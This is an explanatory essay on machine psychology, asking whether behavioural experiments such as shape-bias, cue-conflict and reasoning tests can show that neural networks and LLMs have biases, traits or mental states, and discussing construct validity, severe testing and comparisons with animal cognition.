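# Can behavioural experiments from psychology show that neural networks have psychological properties?

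## Background: psychological experiments on neural networks

Machine psychology is the study of AI systems using experiments modelled on those that psychologists use with people and animals. A researcher gives a program a story, a picture or a questionnaire, records the responses, and draws a conclusion about the process that produced them. Researchers often describe the conclusion in psychological terms, saying that the program has a bias, a personality or some grasp of what other people believe. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the experiments can support such conclusions. The answer depends partly on how the programs work and on what psychological tests measure, even in people.

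### Neural networks and why they are hard to read

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes neural networks as layers of simple processing nodes that pass activation to one another along weighted links, loosely imitating neurons and synapses. Each weight is a number that determines how strongly one node affects the next. A "deep" network has five to several hundred layers between input and output.

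A training program sets the network's weights automatically. Borsboom's *Neural networks* describes the simplest form of training. The network receives an input and produces a response, and the program strengthens the connections that led to a correct response and weakens those that led to a wrong one. Current methods calculate the small change to each weight that would have brought the output closer to the right answer. They do this for all the weights at once and repeat it millions of times.

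A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The right answer is whichever token actually comes next, so nobody needs to label the data. Developers usually train the model further to act as an assistant, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. LLMs can also pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, although nobody programs them to do this. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Psychology* that developers specify neither how an LLM solves a problem nor, in many cases, which problems it can solve.

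Looking at the weights doesn't settle either point. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran a series of classic experiments on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers). Reading them all at one a second would take about 5,500 years. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, point out that fifty years would be too short even for some networks that only classify images. The bigger obstacle is one they quote from Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording: someone can have every weight and every elementary operation of a trained network and still not understand how it works. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot see the weights at all.

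### What a behavioural experiment is

Psychologists cannot observe thoughts directly, so they use behavioural experiments. They vary what a subject is given and infer hidden processes from the subject's responses alone. The method goes back at least to 1868, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used differences in people's response times to separate the stages of perceiving a signal and selecting a response.

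In a simple experiment on how children learn words, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it a made-up name, such as "dax". The child then sees two more objects, one with the same shape in another colour and one with the same colour in another shape, and is asked which is also a dax. Children tend to pick the one with the same shape. If the experimenter has kept size and background constant, these are unlikely to explain the choice. Repeating the result over many objects supports the conclusion that children have a "shape bias" in learning words. This bias helps with the old puzzle of how children work out what a new word means. Someone who hears a strange word while a rabbit runs past could take it to mean rabbits, animals, white things or that one rabbit, but a child who favours shape has far fewer meanings to consider.

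Shape bias, like working memory and extraversion, is a construct, meaning a property that is inferred from behaviour because it cannot be observed directly. The classic paper on constructs, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), defines one as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". This definition was written for people, so it does not directly cover neural networks.

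Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl explain it with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). That correlation is enough to support a prediction about sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. They then imagine that the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does, which no single correlation could have shown.

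Tests of AI systems often lack evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for LLMs. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any such evidence.

### How the practice arose

Psychologists had long used small neural networks as models of human thinking. Researchers later began using psychology's experiments to explain networks that engineers had built for other purposes, especially image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category such as "cat" or "oven". In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave an image classifier the shape-bias experiment, using photographs of objects from a laboratory that studies children. A classifier can't point to an object as a child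 can, so they compared the long lists of numbers into which the network converted the pictures. They gave the new object the name of whichever of two comparison objects had the closer list. The new object was matched with the object of the same shape in 68% of cases, and in 97% with a second set of photographs from the web. More surprisingly, the size of the bias varied a great deal between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, although they classified pictures about equally well.

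Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested shape against texture rather than colour. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were the standard design for images, and ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs. They made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and networks. Across all their experiments, they collected 48,560 responses from 97 people. Counting only answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose by shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so only 22.1% of the time. When they retrained the same design on pictures whose original textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, it chose by shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came largely from the training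 pictures.

For years this was the textbook case of a psychological experiment that exposed a hidden difference between people and machines. Then Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) re-examined it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the original pictures, the misleading texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage with a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. With texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. On this evidence, the network relied on small-scale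 shape, and texture mattered much less than researchers had thought. People and the network still differ, but the difference is no longer the one the original experiment was taken to show. This is a dispute about construct validity, and it arose over a choice between two visual cues, a simpler matter than beliefs or personality.

In April 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues called for a new science that would study intelligent machines as biologists study animals. Their review in *Nature*, *Machine behaviour*, had 23 authors from fields including robotics and anthropology. They adopted the four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. For a machine, development includes its training data, and evolution includes the market forces that lead companies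 to copy some designs and drop others. The researchers also warned that studying a machine's behaviour does not imply that the machine has independent agency, and that its intelligence may prove "qualitatively different—even alien" from that of living things.

Tests from animal research followed within months. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The Animal-AI Environment* that an experiment on an animal assumes that the animal already has some basic functions, such as moving about and wanting food, makes success depend on the skill under study, and removes every other route to success. In a maze with eight arms, for example, a rat that keeps returning to arms it has already emptied shows poor spatial memory, provided that it can't find the food by smell. Beyret and colleagues built a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tubes and balls that stood for food, and wrote 300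 tests for it. An untrained network lacks basic abilities that a rat already has, such as walking around an obstacle, so they also supplied a playground where the programs could first acquire them. More than 60 entrants took part in the accompanying competition, according to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), a later study that put LLMs into the same arena.

LLMs made these experiments far easier to run and much more common, because most psychology experiments reach their subjects partly in words, and an LLM accepts words directly. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve well-known problems from research on reasoning and decision-making. It solved six, and in the other six it made the mistake that people typically make. Binz and Schulz declined to conclude that GPT-3 would pass for a human subject, because its training text probably contained these problems or similar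 ones, which is known as contamination. They therefore also ran longer experiments, using prompts generated by a program. In one of these, GPT-3 chose between two gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems from an existing data set, and did better than chance but worse than people. Binz and Schulz then repeated an analysis by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had compared people's answers to carefully selected pairs of problems. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases they had identified in people.

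Hagendorff and colleagues named the field and distinguished it from benchmarking. A benchmark ranks models by performance, while a psychological experiment is meant to reveal the strategy behind a model's answers, including wrong ones. They also report that the human-like biases of earlier models had largely disappeared in 2024 models. The newer models may have reasoned better, or the test problems may have been in their training data. Either way, a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

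### Four claims that a result may establish

Reports of these experiments slide easily from one sort of conclusion to another, so it helps to give the possible conclusions separate names.

1. A pattern claim: the network responds to a certain kind of input in a certain regular way.
2. A trait claim: the network has a stable disposition, which allows predictions about its behaviour in new situations.
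3. A process claim: the network reaches its responses by a process like the one that produces those responses in people.
4. A mental-state claim: the network believes, wants, feels or understands something, in the full sense in which a person does.

One of the twelve problems describes a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Most people choose the second option, and so did GPT-3, but it cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

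The pattern claim requires only a record of the answers and enough variation in the questions to show what the answers depend on. Much useful work makes only this claim. *Towards a psychological science of neural network behaviour*, a 2022 Cambridge doctoral thesis, used simple experiments with artificial stimuli to study when networks lose an old skill while learning a new one. It gives an easily computed rule of thumb that predicts the loss and can be used without assuming that a network has a mind.

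A trait claim would be that GPT-3 is prone to this fallacy in general, including when the story involves other people and other professions. Constructs are meant to support such predictions. Cronbach and Meehl mention the counsellor who must predict how a client will act in circumstances that no test has covered. GPT-3's answers to another of the twelve problems give reason to doubt that such predictions would hold for it. It correctly named which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule, but it named a wrong pair when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, which should make no difference to the reasoning.

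The process claim also depends on how people reach their answers. A common explanation is that people get the Linda problem wrong because they judge likelihood by resemblance, and Linda resembles their picture of a feminist. GPT-3 might do something similar, or it might reproduce an answer that often follows this story in print, and we can't tell which from its answer alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as still unknown how far the mechanisms in people and LLMs overlap, even where their answers agree.

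The claim that GPT-3 believes Linda is probably a feminist bank teller is a mental-state claim. It could be true even if the process claim were false, because a creature could have beliefs or pains that arise in a very different way from ours, as many people think octopuses do. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, draws a related distinction between possessing an attribute and exhibiting the behaviour that goes with it in humans. He argues that LLM research should follow Cronbach and Meehl in defining a construct by its relations to other constructs and to test results. This approach suits trait claims well. A stricter account of validity requires that the construct exist in the subject and cause the scores, which he finds hard to defend for LLMs.

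### The charge of begging the question

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion has reason to accept. (In everyday speech, the phrase often just means "to raise the question".) For example, a stranger who wants to borrow money might, when asked why anyone should trust him, give his word that he is honest. He may well be honest, but only someone who already trusts him has reason to accept his word.

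Critics of machine psychology argue that it assumes what it is meant to show. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, experiments designed for humans assume an embodied subject with beliefs, desires and a lasting sense of self, none of which LLMs obviously have. Interpreting an LLM's score like a person's requires assuming that the two are comparable, and the critics hold that only someone who already believes the LLM has a psychology has reason to assume that. Defenders such as Taylor and Taylor reply that the human mind is also a black box, and that psychology has learned a great deal about it from behaviour alone. Others openly use the human framework as a starting point. Freiesleben calls its transfer to LLMs "a non-trivial assumption" but recommends beginning with the framework, and expects that results may force changes to it.

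## How a task result becomes a psychological claim

A score on a task is a fact about behaviour. Inferring a bias, a memory or a belief from it takes several more steps, and critics of machine psychology don't all object to the same one.

### The steps of the inference

The shape-bias experiment that Ritter and colleagues ran on an image classifier is simple enough to show every step. They took the construct, shape bias, from research on children and predicted that a network with the bias would match a new object by shape more often than by colour. To test this, they needed a task in which matching by shape and matching by colour gave different answers, so they arranged photographs in threes. In one set, the new object was a silver tuning fork, the colour match was a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings) and the shape match was a black tuning fork. The photographs from the laboratory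 that studied children already had controls for size and background.

Next, they recorded the network's choices and looked for other explanations. They used two measures of how close two pictures were for the network and got similar results. For the photographs from the web, they picked objects unlikely to appear in the network's training data. They attributed the construct to the network only after these checks.

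At least one other explanation remains possible. A black tuning fork is the same kind of object as a silver one, and may share its material and fine detail as well as its outline. A network that responded to any of these similarities would seem to choose by shape. This could partly explain why scores were much higher with the web photographs than with the laboratory's unfamiliar objects, although the backgrounds differed too.

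Hagendorff and colleagues state the method as a rule: if a system has construct X, we expect behaviour Y, and otherwise we expect behaviour Z. For shape bias, Y is a majority of same-shape choices, and Z is an even split or a majority of same-colour choices. Seeing Y is good evidence of X only if a system without X would have behaved differently, which controls are meant to ensure. Failing to see Y is often weak evidence against X. People who know arithmetic and grammar still get easy sums wrong and say ungrammatical sentences, which is why psychologists distinguish performance (what a system does on a given test) from competence (what it is able to do).

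### The case for experimenting on networks

Taylor and Taylor recommend this method partly because they find the usual explanations of a network's decisions too easy to believe. One popular program, LIME, marks the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classification. They ran it on a photograph of a puppy "doing taxes". For the label "toilet tissue", LIME marked a long paper receipt, which makes sense, but also a large area of the puppy's head, which most viewers would probably overlook. In a photograph of a pug wrapped in a blanket, LIME marked the same area for both "bath towel", the network's first guess, and "three-toed sloth", its fourth.

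An experiment tests a stated hypothesis in a way that could show it is false. Engineers at NVIDIA did this with PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. Its steering seemed to follow contours on the ground. To test this, they moved only the contours in some pictures, everything except the contours in others, and the whole picture in a third group. Moving only the contours had about the same effect on the steering as moving the whole picture, and moving everything else had little effect, as expected if the contours controlled the steering.

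Taylor and Taylor want such experiments to form a programme in which researchers document a behaviour, find its cause, find the conditions under which it stops, and then change the network to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The last step would normally be unethical with people. In one of their examples, more of an image network's nodes respond best to horizontal and vertical lines than to slanted ones, a preference that brains share. The neuroscientists Henderson and Serences compared the network with a copy that had random weights, to check that the preference came from training. They then retrained the same design on rotated photographs, and the preferred directions rotated to match.

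Behaviour alone can sometimes reveal how a network is built. Taylor and Taylor timed the responses of MSDNet, an image classifier that can stop early when a picture is easy. The times fell on five distinct levels, which would happen only if the network had exactly five early stopping points. Taylor and Taylor already knew the design, so this was a demonstration rather than a discovery, but anyone could check the answer.

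None of this requires a network to resemble a person. Taylor and Taylor stress that they borrow psychology's methods, and that its findings about people are no reason to expect the same of a network. They also warn against using its statistical methods unchanged. Psychologists can generalise from a sample of people to people at large because human brains share a basic design. Networks have many designs, so a result for one may not apply to another. It may not even apply to a second copy of the same design, since the shape bias varied considerably between copies that differed only in their starting weights.

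### Why matching behaviour is not enough

Suppose that a network passes a well-controlled test and even makes the mistakes that people make. It is tempting to conclude that it works as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find a fallacy behind this conclusion. They were writing about neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain, and they reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

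1. If a model's responses correlate with people's, the model does what people do.
2. This model's responses correlate with people's.
3. Therefore, this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but hardly anyone believes the first premise. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people don't notice, yet a network labels it a gibbon. That network doesn't do what people do, although its answers to ordinary photographs correlate with theirs. Researchers who meet such a case don't deny the correlation, but they say the network needs better training or a better design, so in effect they reject the first premise.

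The defensible premise is the converse, that if a model does what people do, its responses will correlate with people's. But with that premise, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It has the same form as "If it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it has rained." The street could also be wet because a pipe burst. In machine psychology, the equivalent argument is that a network with property X would pass this test, the network passed, and therefore it has X.

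Guest and Martin illustrate the danger with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same from the outside and keep the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who reasoned from one to the other might wrongly conclude that digital clocks need winding.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written out in advance every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but only by looking up lines they wrote. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

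Nobody could build this machine. A twenty-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10<sup>80</sup> forms, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only a tiny fraction of these make sense, but an hour's conversation contains many messages, so there would still be far too many sensible conversations to store. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, because he wanted to show that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But real networks have limited storage, so a network that can answer a very wide range of new questions well can't be relying on lookup alone. A network could pass a short test that has been in print for decades by lookup alone, because the table would be very small.

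A more modest version of the inference is still defensible. Someone who sees that every street in town is wet has good reason to believe that it has rained, because rain explains this better than burst pipes do. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. It has the same logical form as the fallacy, as Guest and Martin point out, but it claims only that X is the best available explanation. It works if researchers have spelled out the serious rival explanations and the experiment would have come out differently had any of those been true instead. It also needs at least one candidate that explains something, and Guest and Martin suspect that their own field may not yet have one. For example, brains and networks both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but that is compatible with everything a brain does, so it doesn't explain any of it.

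### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a test result should change someone's confidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a system that has passed a test of X, the rule is:

odds of X after the pass = odds of X before × (chance of a pass with X ÷ chance of a pass without X)

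Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 that a network has some psychological property X. Systems with X pass a test 90% of the time, and systems without it pass 10% of the time. A pass is then nine times as likely with X as without it, so it raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of about 0.69. If systems without X instead pass 70% of the time, the same pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.29 and raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.24.

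| Chance of a pass with X | Chance of a pass without X | Probability of X after a pass | Probability of X after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The last row covers the case where a system with X would often fail the task for an irrelevant reason, such as misreading the instructions. A failure then lowers the probability that the system has X only from 0.2 to 0.12, which illustrates the distinction between performance and competence.

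The conclusion depends on the second column, how often a system without X would pass. Researchers usually borrow that figure from people or animals, such as young children who have not yet developed an ability or patients who have lost it. A network without the ability may pass in ways a child can't, so its true figure could be much higher. Researchers can sometimes estimate the figure with a control network, like the copy with random weights in the experiment on lines. But a network with random weights also lacks nearly every other ability, so researchers can't use it to estimate how often a capable network without X would pass.

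Passing a second test helps only if it rules out another way of passing without X. In the first row of the table, a second test with the same two figures would raise the probability of X from 0.69 to about 0.95 if the tests are independent. If the second test is a variation on the first, a system that passed the first without X will probably pass again. If that chance is 80%, the probability of X rises only to about 0.72. A hundred similar questions can therefore provide less evidence than three quite different ones.

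### Shape against colour and shape against texture

In research on image classifiers, whether networks showed a bias towards shape depended on which other feature it was tested against. Ritter and colleagues tested shape against colour and found a bias towards shape, while Geirhos and colleagues tested shape against texture and found a bias towards texture. GoogLeNet, an early member of the family of networks that Ritter and colleagues had tested, chose by shape only 31.2% of the time when the alternative was texture. The tasks also differed, since one experiment had networks match pictures and the other had them name pictures. The two results are still compatible, because a network that relies on texture can pick the shape match over the colour match if the shape match also has the right texture.

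Geirhos and colleagues tried to exclude other explanations. They first tested people and networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. The networks might have done worse because they relied on texture, or because they had never been trained on line drawings. Pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another reduce this problem because they look more like photographs. The team made 1,280 of them in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly when each was shown separately. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then a patch of visual noise, which limited further processing in the brain, making the comparison with the networks fairer. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

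Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that, despite these precautions, many of the pictures didn't convey both cues. In one, an elephant's skin completely hides a keyboard. The researchers asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement between their answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the original pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures. People may therefore have overwhelmingly preferred shape partly because they couldn't recognise some of the textures.

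Another problem is that the shape score leaves out answers that match neither cue. It is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% therefore gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The original experiment also considered only its own 16 categories, whereas the networks choose among 1,000 labels. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures on average and the texture in 21%. They named neither in most of the pictures, so the well-known preference for texture applies to only a minority of their answers.

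Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate pictures for shape and texture. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten others, such as brain coral, by texture. Convolutional networks got 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures right. These results show that the networks can use both cues when the pictures are clear, but they don't measure a preference between the cues because the two figures come from different categories.

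The misleading texture in the original pictures also filled the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing this background texture from the test pictures raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining them on pictures in the style of paintings had. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a gain came from changing the test or changing the network.

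This makes it hard to tell whether newer vision models generally recognise things by shape. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still rely mainly on texture, while networks that receive guidance from language during training rely markedly more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift after training modelled on the way human vision develops. Both studies used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and the second used the ratio that Kim and colleagues criticise. The results are good evidence that training affects how networks respond to such pictures, but weaker evidence for the trait claim that the networks have acquired a general disposition to recognise things by shape.

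An experiment by Malhotra and others gives a reason for doubt. They took networks that had learned to favour shape and trained them to classify new figures, which could be told apart by either their overall shape or a detail such as the colour of one segment. The networks relied on the detail, even when the researchers froze 49 of the 50 layers to preserve the earlier learning. People given the same figures relied on shape, and couldn't learn some of the other cues at all.

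### Severe tests

That experiment is part of a broad attack on claims that networks see as people do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that such claims have rarely faced a severe test, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false claim would very probably fail it. In the Bayesian example, this means that a system without X must have a low chance of passing.

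Brain-Score is a public ranking of neural networks by how well they predict the brain activity and behaviour of people and monkeys looking at pictures. Each network's score is averaged over all the pictures, so it doesn't show what the network was responding to. One of the experiments in the ranking compared photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape, but averaging the results removes that comparison.

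Networks can score highly for unexpected reasons. In one experiment, researchers added a pixel to each training photograph that gave away its category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignored the rest of the photograph, even when a person could hardly see the pixel. A later study compared networks trained with similar giveaway patches to recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. The researchers measured how differently each system responded to every pair of pictures, then compared the two sets of differences. When the patches were in certain positions, these networks matched the monkey as well as normally trained networks did.

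Bowers and colleagues prefer experiments that change one thing at a time. In one, people learned to recognise figures made of a few connected lines and then saw two kinds of variant. The first kind moved one line from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse. The second moved two lines, and moved them further, but kept all the above and below relations the same. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely the first. Networks mistook both, even after training on such relations. This is strong evidence against the process claim that these networks recognise objects the way people do. It doesn't show that the networks have no grasp of shape, since theirs could work differently.

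The journal published the article with commentaries by other researchers, and Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied to them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (DNNs are deep neural networks). Several commentators took the article as a call to abandon networks as models of vision, which Bowers and colleagues deny. Wichmann and colleagues saw no evidence that future designs and training would fail where present ones do, and pointed to a network trained on four billion images that did much better on tests of behaviour. Tarr thought the boldest claims about networks were marketing and that few people were confused by them.

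Love and Mok questioned the value of severe testing because they saw little point in refuting models that everyone already knows to be wrong and incomplete. They proposed asking which of the available models is most probable given the data. That is a sensible way to choose between models, but the most probable one may still be poor. The answer also depends on which data are included, as Bowers and colleagues reply. They complain that researchers leave out many findings from psychology because networks can't account for them.

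Golan and colleagues defended the use of large collections of natural pictures. They argued that a controlled experiment reflects its designer's assumptions and may miss what makes vision difficult in real conditions, so a good model should account for both kinds of data. Bowers and colleagues answered that collections of natural pictures also have hidden assumptions, and that different collections give different results. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. DiCarlo and colleagues announced that Brain-Score would add a controlled experiment on shape, and Bowers and colleagues accept that networks sometimes pass such experiments. For example, networks trained without labels reproduced people's illusions about how glossy a surface is, whereas networks trained with labels did not.

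Their reply also shows why controls matter. A network trained to recognise objects divided colours into categories, roughly as people do, and its developers inferred that colour categories arise from learning to recognise objects. An appendix to their paper reported that an untrained network showed some of the same effect, so training can't be the whole explanation, though it may have strengthened the effect.

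The argument has since moved on to language models. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, supported the demand for severe tests, and Bowers added a comment about Centaur, a language model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted unseen responses better than psychologists' own models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and others then asked it to repeat lists of digits, a standard test of short-term memory. People manage about seven digits, but Centaur often repeated 256 correctly. *Nature*, which had published the model, declined to print the critique, partly on the ground that Centaur's developers had never called it a theory. This defence is fair if Centaur is meant only to predict what people will do. But accepting it means giving up the process claim, and with it any suggestion that Centaur's success in 159 experiments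 shows that it remembers or decides as people do.

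## The assumption that a network is comparable to an organism

To test short-term memory, an experimenter reads out a list of digits once and asks the participant to repeat it. People have to hold the digits in mind because they can't go back to the list, but an LLM still has the list in its input while it answers. So when Centaur repeated 256 digits, it didn't show an enormous version of human short-term memory, because the task doesn't measure the same construct in an LLM as it does in people.

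The comparability assumption is that a network resembles people or animals closely enough for their tests to mean the same thing when the network takes them. Anyone who interprets a network's score as they would a person's makes this assumption. Researchers who study animals have argued about their own version for over a century, and they have better grounds for it than researchers who study networks.

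### What has to be alike

At the very least, the subject must perceive what the experimenter meant to present. Researchers usually have to rewrite an experiment as text for an LLM, which can change the task. A choice between pictures scattered over a screen becomes a choice from a list, so the options now have an order. Even plain text isn't quite the same stimulus for an LLM as for a person, since the LLM receives tokens rather than letters.

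The subject also needs a reason to respond. Hunger gives a rat a reason to look for food in a maze, and a student in a laboratory may want the money or to do well. Chimpanzees did badly in some tests of whether they understand what others see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, researchers attribute some of these failures to tasks that were too unlike a chimpanzee's normal life. An LLM answers almost any question because developers have trained it to. This training avoids the problem of bored subjects but makes preferences hard to interpret. An LLM that picks one of two imaginary gambles wins and loses nothing, whereas a rat that prefers one food to another gets to eat it.

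Many tests depend on the subject having a certain learning history. The "dax" experiment works because no child has heard the word before. Upbringing matters even within a species, since captive great apes learn to point and to use signs that wild apes don't. An LLM's training data contain more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and often include the test itself.

The plausible rival explanations must also be similar for the network and the organism, because they determine which controls an experiment needs. Crows drop nuts onto roads and collect them once they have cracked. They may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or they may simply be dropping nuts from a height, as crows did long before there were cars. To find out, researchers can check whether crows drop more nuts when a car is coming, while controlling for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest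 nut tree. These controls are sensible for crows, but they would not rule out the shortcuts that researchers have found in networks, such as relying on a single pixel that reveals the answer.

How much likeness researchers have to assume depends on what they want to conclude. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 changed its answer when they listed the same four cards in a different order. They were comparing GPT-3 with itself, so they hardly had to assume that it was like a person. Someone who looks up an LLM's score in a table of human scores has to assume all four kinds of likeness.

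### Common ancestry

Evolution gives researchers a reason to expect similarities between humans and other animals before they run any test. Humans and chimpanzees, for example, share an ancestor that lived six to eight million years ago. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued from this shared ancestry that if a mental trait causes some behaviour in humans, and chimpanzees behave the same way, the same trait probably causes it in them. The trait need then have evolved only once, in a common ancestor, whereas otherwise two different causes must have evolved. Biologists call the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes the most parsimonious, and de Waal took parsimony as a guide to probability.

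In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2018) agrees that the shared trait is more parsimonious but doubts that this makes it more probable. Further assumptions determine whether a common cause explains a similarity better than separate causes, and some of them favour separate causes. He defends the more modest claim that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too.

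A simplified calculation shows why shared ancestry supports inferences from humans to chimpanzees much more strongly than inferences from humans to octopuses. Suppose the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was as likely to have a trait as not, and each line of descent has a 0.9 chance of still matching the ancestor on that trait. Learning that humans have the trait then raises the probability that chimpanzees have it from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The human and octopus lines separated much longer ago, so each might have only a 0.6 chance of still matching their common ancestor, and the probability would then rise only to 0.52.

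Shared ancestry cannot support the comparison, because networks have no ancestor in common with us. Engineers borrowed the idea of connected nodes from the brain, but little else. Katyal, Parent and Alicea (2021), in *Connectionism, Complexity, and Living Systems*, point out that the nodes of a standard network are all of one generic kind, whereas a brain has many types of cell, communicates by chemical as well as electrical signals, and starts with structure that its genes helped to build.

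Appeals to parsimony often depend on a background theory about the particular subject, as Sober observes in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*. For de Waal's argument about chimpanzees, that theory is evolution by common descent. People sometimes argue in a similar way that a human-like mind is the simplest explanation of an LLM's human-like answers, but nothing equivalent to common descent connects an LLM to the people whose writing it was trained on.

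### Similar solutions to similar problems

Living things can also be alike because they faced similar problems. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago, so they don't go back for worms that have rotted. Cuttlefish also seem to keep track of what they ate, where, and when. Their lineages split more than 550 million years ago, so if both animals have this kind of memory, it may well have evolved twice.

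Networks might come to resemble animals in the same way, since training keeps whatever improves performance. This is probably why image networks and brains share a preference for horizontal and vertical lines. Katyal and colleagues mention another example, a network that came to represent temperature much as a zebrafish's brain does.

This makes it reasonable to look for shared constructs in networks, but it is weak evidence that a network has any particular one. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that convergence is harder to establish than inheritance even in animals, because researchers must know which problem a trait solved and what limited the possible solutions. Researchers know exactly what a network was trained to do, but animals seldom have to do the same task. For example, classifying images is a small part of what animals use vision for, and no animal sorts them into a thousand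 labelled categories, as some networks are trained to do.

Similar functions can also have very different mechanisms. A bat's wing consists of long fingers, and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. Convergence is therefore better evidence of what a network can do than of how it does it. Even when programs and people face the same problem, their abilities may resemble each other only partly. Voudouris and others compared programs in the Animal-AI arena with children aged six to ten. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were better at keeping track of hidden objects and finding a way round obstacles.

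The most general defence of comparability is the thesis that cognition "can emerge from many structurally distinct systems, if they are arranged ...". Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) call this the cognition thesis in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*. They see it as implicit in the history of psychology. Researchers looked for cognition first in primates, birds and whales, then in bees, ants and octopuses, and in the past decade also in plants, bacteria and slime moulds, which have no neurons. On this view, it would be arbitrary to rule out computers in advance.

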